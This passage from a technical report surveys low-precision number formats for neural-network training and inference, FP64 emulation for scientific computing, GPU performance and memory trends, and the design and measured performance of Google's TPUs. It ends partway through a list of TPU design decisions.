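These gaps are smaller than any from a full comparison, but the method may understate the harm from low precision. Each branch started from a model trained entirely in NVFP4 and ran for less than half a percent of the training. The 0.03 percent figure is the least reliable, because the run was becoming unstable at that point. The BF16 branch became unstable too, so low precision probably wasn't the cause.

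Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) ran full comparisons on one trillion tokens in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* With the last 15 percent of the network in BF16, their best recipe's final loss was less than 1.2 percent above BF16's on a model with 8 billion weights and less than 0.81 percent above it on one with 30 billion. With every layer in NVFP4, the smaller model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on. That casts doubt on short tests, including *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-weight model for 64 billion tokens. *Full-Stack FP4* also used 4-bit attention and a 4-bit optimiser (the routine that updates the weights), and its model's final loss was 0.84 percent above BF16's.

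The speedup is also much smaller than the peak ratings suggest. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports timings for Llama-type models with 8 billion weights and loss figures from runs of up to 160 billion tokens.

| Method | Thousand tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Final loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18.8 | 1.00 | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's library, last four blocks in BF16 | 27.1 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
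| NVFP4, NVIDIA's library | 27.6 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| MXFP4, Hu's own kernels | 37.2 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

Tensor cores run four to six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, but the GPU also spends time finding the scales, packing the numbers and writing intermediate results to memory. Hu's kernels save some of that time by packing and multiplying in one pass.

Loss may also be the wrong measure for comparing number formats. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times, and then asked for facts such as a person's birthplace. On biographies alone, the final losses in NVFP4 and BF16 differed by about 0.5 percent, but the NVFP4 model had to see a fact 1.32 times as often to recall it equally well. When they mixed the biographies into web text, the losses differed by 2 percent and the NVFP4 model had to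 see a fact 1.52 times as often. Average loss understates the difference in recall because it mostly reflects common facts, which both models learn. In the biography-only test, the most frequent of the nine groups of biographies supplied half the text.

Lu and Zhang trace part of the slower learning to Adam, the usual optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Rounding noise makes the gradients look larger, so Adam takes smaller steps, and part of each step is noise. A higher learning rate didn't fix the problem. If large models learned rare facts this much more slowly, a run 1.47 times as fast would save almost no time in learning them. But the models tested had fewer than 100 million weights, the main tests put every linear layer in the transformer blocks into NVFP4, and Lu and Zhang emulated the format on a gaming card. Their adaptation of NVIDIA's recipe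 removed 42 percent of the slowdown on biographies alone and perhaps an eighth on web text.

### Quantizing after training, and one or two bits

Many people only run models that are already trained, and they can save memory by quantizing them, which means rounding their weights to a shorter format. INT8 works badly for some networks because its values are evenly spaced. Patel and Singh report that large language models have some activations about 100 times larger than typical ones, always in the same few channels (positions in the list of numbers that represents a token). If the largest activation is 100, the INT8 step is about 0.8, so a typical value near 1 can only become 0, 0.8 or 1.6. FP8 spaces its values more finely near zero. Micikevicius and colleagues found that BERT Base scored 88.2 on a reading-comprehension test when run in 16 bits, 88.1 in FP8 and 76.9 in INT8.

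Newer methods work around the outliers. LLM.int8() keeps the affected channels in 16 bits, and SmoothQuant rescales each channel to move the difficulty from the activations to the weights. Other methods, such as GPTQ, round only the weights. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error, so it can store them in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a finished BF16 model with its released NVFP4 version. Both fixed 52.2 percent of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. The NVFP4 version scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a set of professional tasks.

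Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of rounding does more harm to models trained on more data per weight. Beyond some point, further training makes the quantized model worse, perhaps because the weights hold more information and have less room for error. Training in low precision from the start makes a model more robust to rounding later.

At the extreme, BitNet (2023) and its successors use weights with only two or three possible values. A weight of −1, 0 or 1 carries 1.58 bits and turns each multiplication into an addition, a subtraction or nothing. Stored at two bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model would take 17.5 GB. An H100 could read it 191 times a second, instead of 48 times at one byte per weight, so decode for one user could be about four times as fast. Training benefits much less, because it usually keeps the activations and gradients in longer formats, and the GPU still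 multiplies in those.

The evidence that such models match ordinary ones is much weaker than it is for four-bit models. Micikevicius and colleagues judged in 2022 that one-bit networks had not kept the quality many applications need, and Lu and Zhang cite a 2026 paper on the collapse of ternary (three-valued) training. However, Kumar and colleagues note that changes to a network's design, which their own formula doesn't account for, can close much of the gap.

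### Simulations that need FP64

Small errors can grow large in a physical simulation. Suppose a program calculates the steady temperature at 10,000 points along a rod by solving one equation per point. In the worst case, solving the equations magnifies rounding errors about 40 million times. FP32 rounds numbers by up to 6 parts in 100 million, so its answer might have no correct digits. FP64 would give about eight.

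By the square rule, however, an FP64 multiplier is about 700 times the size of an FP4 one. NVIDIA has stopped adding FP64 units, while its low-precision speeds have risen sharply. It advertises 50 petaflops for Rubin in NVFP4, about 1,500 times the chip's native FP64 speed. The table gives peak FP64 speeds in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), from The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* and Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*.

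| GPU | Ordinary units | Matrix units | Matrix products, emulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 34 | 67 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 40 | 150 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 33 | 200 |
| AMD MI300X | 82 | 163 | – |
| AMD MI430X (projected) | 200 | not announced | – |

The Next Platform estimated in 2025 that a teraflop of FP64 matrix arithmetic cost $291 on an H100, $875 on a B200 and $138 on an MI300X. The MI430X figure is an engineering projection AMD (2026) made in April.

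### Refining and emulating FP64

Some programs can do most of their work in a short format and still get an FP64 answer. The method, called iterative refinement, solves the problem roughly, measures the remaining error in FP64 and solves roughly for a correction. For example, to solve 3x = 1 with 0.3 as a rough value for 1/3, the method starts with x = 0.3. The error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03. The new x is 0.33, the next correction is 0.003, and each round adds a correct digit.

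With n equations, the rough solution takes about (2/3)n³ operations and each correction about 4n². For 100,000 equations, a correction takes less than a ten-thousandth as many operations as the rough solution, so nearly all the work can run on tensor cores. The HPL-MxP benchmark measures this approach. El Capitan runs it 9.2 times as fast as the all-FP64 version, and LineShine runs it 3.6 times as fast. But the benchmark uses easy equations. Basic refinement works only if the factor by which the equations magnify errors, multiplied by the short format's rounding error, is below one. The heated-rod equations could fail this condition even in FP32.

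A more general method is to build FP64 products out of short ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using two-digit pieces, calculate 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, shift each by the right number of places and add them to get 7,006,652. The *Ozaki scheme* does this for whole matrices, splitting each into several matrices of short numbers that tensor cores can multiply. The pieces must be short enough for their sums to be exact. *GAMM ANLA2025* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains that tensor cores always round towards zero, so their errors tend to accumulate instead of cancelling, which can make the total error about 64 times as large over 4,096 additions.

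NVIDIA added emulated FP64 matrix products to its cuBLAS library in an update to CUDA 13.0. Argonne National Laboratory's study plan, *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, cites speedups of up to 13.2 times on Blackwell. That figure is probably for a workstation card with very little native FP64, since the B200 gains less than fourfold. The laboratory wants to know when emulation is safe, because how fast it runs may depend on the data. Numbers that differ widely in size must be split into more pieces, which requires more products.

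AMD objects that the pieces take up scarce HBM, and many simulations are already short of memory. In *Nvidia hits 200 teraFLOP emulated FP64 for scientific computing* (Gülen, 2026), AMD's Nicholas Malaya estimates that 60 to 70 percent of scientific workloads would gain little from emulation. Many of those would gain little from more native FP64 either, because memory bandwidth limits them. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector takes two operations for every 12 bytes of matrix (an 8-byte number and a 4-byte index), so the B200's 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth limits it to about 1.3 teraflops, 3 percent of its native FP64 peak. The programs with the most to lose do a lot of FP64 arithmetic on each number they fetch, but not as matrix products. For them, a Rubin GPU's peak speed is no higher than that of an H100 from 2022. Supercomputing centres are still buying Rubin. In June,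 NVIDIA (2026) named the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center as customers.

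## Trend data on chip performance, memory and remaining room

NVIDIA credits the growth in its GPUs' speed to five sources, the largest of which is shorter number formats. In November 2024 Dally gave the speed of the 2012 K20X as 3.94 trillion operations per second and that of the 2024 B200 as 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times as fast. Dally's earlier version of the list, from August 2023, covers the ten years to the H100.

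| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2022 | 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Dot-product and matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip area | – | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Gain in rated speed | 1,015 | 5,076 |

### Checking the breakdown

These are peak speeds for different kinds of operation. The K20X figure is for FP32, the shortest format that chip had. The B200 figure is for FP4 with half the weights equal to zero. In a 16-bit format and without the zeros, the B200 does about 2,500 trillion operations per second, which is 635 times the K20X's speed, or about 320 times for each of the B200's two dies (separate pieces of silicon).

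The factors multiply to roughly the right totals, but this is a weak check. In the 2023 list, the 12.5 for instructions is exactly 1,000 divided by the other three factors, so Dally may have calculated it as a remainder. The 32 for number formats is also debatable. Going from 32 bits to four makes each number an eighth as wide. The gain is 8 if halving the width doubles the speed, and 64 if energy falls with the square of the width, so Dally's figure lies between the two. If the gain is 8, another factor of four would have to come from something else, such as giving more of the chip to multipliers.

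Dally also put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times. Since the GPU is 5,000 times as fast, its power use must have risen about fourfold. The silicon area only doubled, so each square millimetre now gives off about twice as much heat as in 2012.

Manufacturing has contributed less than the industry's nanometre labels suggest. In his 2026 Singapore lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said that going from 28 nanometres to 4 ought to have given about a sevenfold gain, but performance per watt only tripled. He called the nanometre figures "a little bit made up" and said that the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters more, had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three.

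### Trends at a fixed precision

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the trend separately for each number format, from the mid-2000s to 2025. The last column of the table shows the total change that 12 years at each rate would produce.

| Measure | Doubling time (years) | Gain in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 arithmetic | 1.43 | 340 |
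| FP32 arithmetic | 1.67 | 150 |
| FP64 arithmetic | 2.05 to 3.79 | 9 to 58 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 11 to 13 |
| Release price | 5.03 | 5 |

Dally's 5,000-fold gain in 12 years is a doubling about every year. The MIT group says that mixing formats in this way, as NVIDIA does for Huang's law (named after its chief executive), makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it was.

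Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives almost the same rate as the MIT group: performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, doubling every year and a half. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) had reported slower growth, with FP32 speed doubling every 2.3 years. That study counted tensor cores separately, as a one-time jump. On the same GPU, they were on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 as the ordinary units in FP32, and about 13 times as fast in INT8. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that tensor cores belong in the trend. Including them is reasonable for measuring past growth, but it makes the trend less useful for predicting future growth, because a chip can gain tensor cores only once.

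Performance per dollar has also grown, though less smoothly. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the width of its numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. By that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

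### The accelerator wall

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued in 2019 that gains from specialised chips, or accelerators, would soon run out, a limit they called the accelerator wall. According to *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), their argument starts with the number of transistors a chip can use. A 5-nanometre chip can hold 100 billion transistors but cannot use them all, a problem engineers call dark silicon, so the number of useful transistors levels off. Designers can arrange a fixed number of transistors in only so many ways, and each further change helps less once they have found a good arrangement.

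NVIDIA's record is evidence against the "soon". Its Quadro RTX 8000 of 2018 did 261 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The B200 does about 5,000 trillion without skipping zeros, which is 19 times as many, or nearly 10 times as many per die. Better manufacturing can't explain most of that gain if it gave only a factor of 3 over the whole 12 years.

The latest step, from the H100 to the B200, looks more like the predicted wall. Comparing Dally's 2023 and 2024 lists shows that its fivefold gain came from a shorter number format (2x), a second die (2x) and slightly better manufacturing (1.2x). Neither instructions nor sparsity added anything.

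Google's engineers reply that their TPUs have already got past the wall. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak speed per supercomputer rose 3,600 times from 2017 to 2025, because each chip became 100 times as fast and Google connected 36 times as many of them. Part of the gain per chip comes from comparing BF16 speed in 2017 with FP8 speed in 2025. Measured in BF16 in both years, each chip became 50 times as fast, a doubling every 1.4 years, the same as the MIT group's figure for NVIDIA.

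The reply is only partly relevant, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff were writing about chips, and connecting more of them does not show anything about the returns to specialisation. The 50-fold gain per chip is better evidence. Google's supercomputers are rated to draw 123 times as much power as in 2017, so in BF16 they do about 15 times as much work per watt. If manufacturing contributed about as much to that gain as Dally estimates it did for NVIDIA, design contributed roughly a fivefold gain over five generations.

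Connecting more chips matters to customers because no single chip has kept up with demand. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips improve 1.6 times a year, so the other factor of three has to come from using more chips or training for longer. Dally similarly attributes a ten-million-fold increase since 2012 to a 5,000-fold gain from each GPU and a 2,000-fold gain from running many at once.

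### The memory wall

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Ma and Patterson calculate that the FP64 speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing.

The gap is wider for neural networks because NVIDIA has favoured their shorter number formats over FP64. The H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second are about 500 times the K20X's FP32 speed, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A program must therefore do about 30 times as many operations on each byte to keep the chip busy. But the K20X needed four bytes for each number and the H100 needs one, so the number of values arriving per second rose 68-fold, and the operations needed per value rose only about sevenfold. Shorter formats have offset much of the slower growth in memory bandwidth, but that help will end when the formats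 stop shrinking.

Ma and Patterson's table of HBM generations shows how memory makers raised the bandwidth of a single stack:

| Generation | Year | Connections (pins) | Gigabits per second per pin | Gigabytes per second per stack | Largest stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 |
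| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 |

Bandwidth per HBM stack doubled about every 3.3 years. Until 2023, all of the gain came from faster pins. HBM4's pins are slower than HBM3E's, and its stacks have higher bandwidth only because they have twice as many pins. GPU designers also added stacks, from four on the V100 to eight on Blackwell. Adding more is hard because the memory connections sit along the edges of the die, and a die's edge length grows more slowly than its area.

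HBM is also becoming more expensive per gigabyte, which is unusual for memory. Ma and Patterson report that the price of a gigabyte of HBM and the price of a gigabyte per second of its bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. They attribute this to the difficulty of manufacturing taller stacks of denser chips. For DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers, the price of capacity fell to 54% of its 2022 level by 2025, and the price of bandwidth fell to 45%. Their HBM figures come from a bank's 2024 report, so the 2025 price was presumably a forecast.

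All memory prices jumped in 2026 because demand was higher than manufacturers had expected. Epoch AI found that AI chips had used more than 90 percent of the HBM made in 2025. Ma and Patterson still expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to diverge in the long run. The capacity of a single ordinary memory chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten.

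Chip buyers appear to be responding. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The index used for the agent estimate counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so the newest chips are probably better balanced than one would guess from their peak speeds.

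### Which gains can repeat

The matrix instructions, which gave a 12.5-fold gain, have the least room for further improvement because instruction overhead has already fallen to about a tenth of a GPU's energy use.

Number formats can be halved twice more, from four bits to two and then to one. If each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, but the training experiments suggest that accuracy would suffer well before that point. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further", and Del Sozzo and colleagues call continued gains from this source implausible. Dally is more hopeful. He told the Singapore audience that formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that a technique called arithmetic coding can store values in less than one bit each on average. That would reduce memory traffic, but the chip would presumably have to decode the values before multiplying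 them.

Another approach is to get more accuracy from the same bits. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all lie within 0.2 of zero. Four bits can represent sixteen values, which are 0.107 apart if spaced evenly across the whole range. If the program instead clips weights beyond ±0.2 to ±0.2, the values are 0.027 apart, and most weights round four times as accurately while a few outliers round badly. Dally says that at the best cut-off, four bits are almost as good as six. But he also credits this method with making NVFP4 work, so NVIDIA has already used much of the gain.

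Dally has also proposed logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent, for example in steps of a quarter. Each value is then 1.19 times the one before, and the worst rounding error is 9 percent across the whole range, compared with 13 percent for a four-bit floating-point format. Multiplying two such numbers is easy because it only requires adding their exponents. Adding them takes more work, but a chip can group thousands of products by exponent and convert each group's total once at the end. Dally concedes that the format has not caught on because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

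Sparsity could perhaps double speed again if only one weight in four were nonzero, provided that the network stayed accurate. NVIDIA's scheme requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. The user sets the smallest weights to zero and retrains the rest to compensate. The chip then stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, and selects the matching inputs. Dally's 2023 list of future directions includes lower densities of nonzero weights. But he spent four or five years after 2015 finding a form of sparsity that hardware could use, and he describes several of his own published ideas as bad ones.

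A single die can't grow much larger, because lithography machines print a limited area in one exposure and each of the B200's two dies is already about that size. NVIDIA can join more dies in one package, but each die adds cost and power use, so speed per dollar and per watt stay about the same.

Manufacturing will probably keep improving slowly. The gains are uneven because arithmetic circuits are still shrinking faster than SRAM. In Google's TPUs, for example, on-chip memory only quadrupled from 2017 to 2025, while BF16 speed rose 50-fold. Dally told the same audience that NVIDIA gets less improvement from each new process and more from design.

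In January 2026 John Hennessy of Stanford wrote that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over and that the "easy gains" had been "largely harvested". He said arithmetic is the easiest thing to keep scaling, but arithmetic per watt lags behind, and further progress needs new algorithms, models and chip designs together.

In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. At NVIDIA's past rate of 1,250 times in 12 years, a tenfold gain took a little under four years. He said in Singapore that there was still room for "a bunch of doublings", and NUS (2026), which hosted him, reported that he also saw substantial room to improve energy efficiency. His chart has seven steps between 2012 and 2024. If future steps came at the same pace and each doubled the speed, a GPU would be about 60 times as fast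 after ten years, compared with a 1,000-fold gain in the ten years to 2022.

### How close silicon is to its limits

The laws of physics leave far more room for improving chips' energy efficiency than engineering does. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules for each 8-bit operation. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, that would be about 120,000 times Landauer's minimum.

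No transistor comes near the Landauer bound, because a working circuit must also switch reliably and charge the wires that connect its parts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Epoch AI, estimates the efficiency limit of ordinary silicon after accounting for switching, wires and leakage. Its central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

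How long that would last depends on the rate of progress. Epoch AI's current overview gives two inconsistent rates of efficiency gain for leading chips, 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years (29 percent a year). At those rates, silicon would reach the estimated limit 16 to 21 years after 2023, in about 2039 to 2044.

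## Evidence from custom chips in service, above all Google's TPUs

Google has run its own neural-network chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), in its data centres since 2015. They are the best available test of whether a chip designed for one kind of work can beat GPUs, which keep adding similar circuits. Google's engineers measured the first TPU on real services, but they also chose the rival chips, the programs and the units used to compare them.

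### How a systolic array multiplies

The TPU's matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each hold a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. In the TPU's version the weights stay in place, inputs move right along the rows, and running sums move down the columns.

Suppose a layer has three outputs, with weights (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Each column of a 3 by 3 grid holds the weights for one output, so the left column holds 1, 2 and 3 from top to bottom. Three input lists arrive, (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 2), with a new list starting every clock cycle. A list's first number enters the top row, its second enters the middle row a cycle later, and its third enters the bottom row a cycle after that. In the left column, the first list goes through these steps:

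- Cycle 1: the top cell multiplies the input 1 by its weight 1. It passes the sum, 1, down and the input to the right.
- Cycle 2: the middle cell calculates 2 × 2, adds the 1 from above and passes 5 down. Meanwhile the top cell of the next column multiplies the first input by its own weight, 4, and the top-left cell starts on the second list.
- Cycle 3: the bottom cell calculates 3 × 3, adds 5 and sends out 14, the first finished output.

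Because of the staggered start, each running sum reaches a cell in the same cycle as the input it needs. The other outputs follow in a diagonal wave:

| Cycle | Cells working | First list | Second list | Third list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | – | – |
| 4 | 7 | 32 | 7 | – |
| 5 | 6 | 50 | 19 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | – | 31 | 29 |
| 7 | 1 | – | – | 47 |

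The grid finishes all 27 multiply-adds in seven cycles, with fewer than four of its nine cells working on average. Longer runs leave far fewer cells idle. A hundred lists would take 104 cycles and keep the cells busy 96 percent of the time.

The main benefit is less data traffic. A processor that fetched everything for each of the 27 multiply-adds would make 108 register accesses, because each one reads a weight, an input and a running sum and writes a new sum. The grid reads nine weights and nine inputs and writes nine sums. Numbers still move at every step, but only to the next cell. On the TPU's 256 by 256 grid, one read of an input serves 256 multiply-adds. Norman Jouppi, the first TPU's senior architect, says in lecture slides that the arrays reuse fetched data more than 100 times and cut the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. He also notes that the idea dates from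 the 1970s and that mainstream computer designers had largely forgotten it.

### The first TPU against a CPU and a GPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. Its engineers then designed, built and deployed a chip for inference in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. Google kept buying GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip.

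TPU v1 sat on a card in an ordinary server, whose CPU sent it only about a dozen kinds of instructions. Its grid of 65,536 multiply-add units worked on 8-bit integers at 700 MHz, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. The chip had 28 MB of on-chip memory under software control and no caches, branch predictor or multithreading. Control circuits took up 2 percent of its area.

The team compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, counting each chip separately because a K80 card holds two. The tests used six of Google's own programs, which together represented 95 percent of its neural-network inference. In July 2016, simple multilayer networks (MLPs) accounted for 61 percent of TPU use, LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time, for 29 percent, and convolutional networks (CNNs) for only 5 percent.

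| Program | K80 speed (Haswell = 1) | TPU speed (Haswell = 1) | TPU's share of its own peak | Multiply-adds per byte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 13% | 200 |
| MLP1 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 11% | 168 |
| LSTM0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 4% | 64 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3% | 96 |
| CNN0 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 93% | 2,888 |
| CNN1 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 15% | 1,750 |

The study's main result is that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips. With the programs weighted by how much Google used them, it was 15.3 times as fast as the K80 and 29.2 times as fast as the Haswell, though on one program, LSTM1, it was no faster than the K80.

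Part of the GPU's poor showing came from a time limit. The developers of MLP0 required 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds. The K80 GPU could meet that only with batches of 16, at 37 percent of its best throughput, while the TPU could run batches of 200, at 80 percent. Under the limit, the TPU was 16.7 times as fast. If each chip had run at its best throughput, which the K80 reached at only 8.3 milliseconds, the TPU would have been 7.7 times as fast. Still, the limit reflected a real demand from Google's developers, whose insistence on quick answers surprised the chip's designers.

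The study's other headline figure, 30 to 80 times the performance per watt, leaves out the host server's power. Without the host, the TPU did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the K80 and 41 to 83 times as much as the Haswell, depending on how the team averaged results across the programs. With the host included, the ranges fall to 14 to 16 times and 17 to 34 times. All these figures are for busy machines. At 10 percent of full load on CNN0, the TPU still drew 88 percent of its full-load power, compared with 66 percent for the K80 and 56 percent for the Haswell.

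The CPU baseline was also weaker than it could have been. The TPU used 8-bit integers while the CPU used floating point, because the team had converted only one program to 8 bits on the CPU. That program ran about 3.5 times faster than in floating point. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that if every program had gained as much, the TPU would have delivered 12 to 24 times the Haswell's performance per watt. They also ran the K80 with its boost mode off, citing power and cooling, and excluded NVIDIA's newer Maxwell GPUs because those chips lacked memory error protection.

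GPUs soon gained fast arithmetic on short formats too. NVIDIA's P40, which came too late for the comparison, had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's and 17 times the K80's FP32 peak as tested. It needed 250 watts, compared with 75 for the TPU. Much of the 2017 result therefore reflects the K80's lack of fast 8-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA added in later GPUs.

### Too little memory bandwidth

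TPU v1 read its weights from ordinary memory at 34 gigabytes per second. The corner of its roofline was therefore at 1,350 multiply-adds, or 2,700 operations, per byte, more than four times the H100's figure. Only the convolutional networks did that many multiply-adds per byte. MLP0 did 200, which capped it at 13.6 trillion operations per second, and it reached 12.3 trillion. On the MLPs and LSTMs, the grid spent 44 to 62 percent of its cycles waiting for weights.

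Jouppi and colleagues used a performance model to estimate how design changes would have affected the chip's speed. In the model, quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the chip three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock speed did almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs, and enlarging the grid from 256 by 256 to 512 by 512 slightly reduced average performance. One LSTM1 matrix, for example, measures 600 by 600. A 256-wide grid needs nine tiles of weights to cover it, and each takes 2 microseconds to load, for a total of 18. A 512-wide grid needs only four tiles, but each takes 8 microseconds, for a total of 32.

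Giving the TPU the K80's graphics memory would have made it 3.9 times as fast on the weighted average, or 3.2 times after counting the time spent exchanging data with the host. The change would have added about 10 watts per chip, but the team left it out because of the 15-month schedule. This part of the study is more convincing than the headline ratios because Google was reporting a weakness in its own product, and the next TPU fixed it.

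### Five generations of training chips

TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017, could train networks as well as run them. It used HBM, which gave it 700 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 20 times that of TPU v1. (Google's 2026 review, by Jouppi and colleagues, gives 30 times, but the review's own table doesn't support that.) The table here takes its figures from the review, and the operations per byte are calculated from them.

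| Chip | Year | Peak (trillion operations/s) | HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte to stay busy | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 (BF16) | 700 | 66 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 (BF16) | 900 | 137 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 (BF16) | 1,200 | 229 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 (BF16 or FP8) | 2,765 | 166 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 4,614 (FP8) | 7,300 | 632 | 9,216 |

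A pod is a group of TPUs connected by Google's own links to form one supercomputer. The review's thirtyfold gain in performance per watt includes a factor of two from the change of number format, as does the 3,600-fold gain in peak speed per pod. The performance-per-watt figure is peak speed divided by rated power, not a measurement from a running program. Most of the gain came between v5p and Ironwood, which improved 5.6-fold by this calculation. The review also gives the emissions from electricity per operation that programs actually used, which is closer to delivered efficiency. By that measure, Ironwood was about 3.7 times better than v5p.

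Memory bandwidth limits Google's chips, as it does NVIDIA's. Bandwidth grew only tenfold, far less than arithmetic speed, so programs must do much more arithmetic on each byte they load to keep the newer chips busy.

Sceptics had warned that a chip designed around one year's neural networks would be useless for the next year's, since a chip takes two to three years to design and deploy. Google's mix of work did change greatly after 2016, when MLPs dominated. By 2019 and 2020 the main types were about equally common. Within 15 months of the paper that introduced them, transformers already made up 21 percent. They reached 60 percent in 2022 and 74 percent in 2026, while the LSTM family has almost vanished.

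The TPU's design barely changed between v2 and Ironwood, and the same block diagram describes both. Each chip has two large processors, which Google calls TensorCores (NVIDIA's tensor cores are only parts of a processor). Each TensorCore has systolic arrays for matrices and a vector unit for everything else. Later generations mostly have more and larger copies of the same parts. The design still worked when models changed from MLPs and LSTMs to transformers because all three spend most of their arithmetic on matrix products. Google also built a more specialised part, the SparseCore, to look up entries in the huge tables of recommendation systems. It takes up about 5 percent of the chip's area and now also combines results from many chips during transformer training.

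Some of the stability may instead come from the models adapting to the chip. Google designs the chips, the compiler and many of the models, which its engineers present as a strength. Researchers who train on TPUs every day are likely to favour networks that run well on them, as the hardware lottery hypothesis would predict.

### Keeping thousands of chips running

Evidence from service can show whether a large machine stays up, which peak ratings can't. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host CPUs, one for every four TPUs. If each host worked 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently of the others, all of them would be working at once only about 10 percent of the time.

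Since TPU v4, Google has grouped its chips in cubes of 64 and linked the cubes through optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. When a chip fails, the switches connect a spare cube in place of the one containing it. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each take 128 of them, leaving 16 spare.

Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, in more than one data centre. Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93 percent, meaning the run made useful progress 93 percent of the time. Gemini 1.0, trained on a smaller number of TPU v4 chips, reached 97 percent. These are good results for machines of this size, and they show that chips other than GPUs can train a leading model. Goodput doesn't measure what share of peak speed the chips reached while running, and the review gives no such figure for any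 rival.

### How alike GPUs and TPUs have become

The review lists six decisions from TPU v2 that other makers of training chips went on to adopt, in order of importance:

1. Systolic arrays for matrix products.
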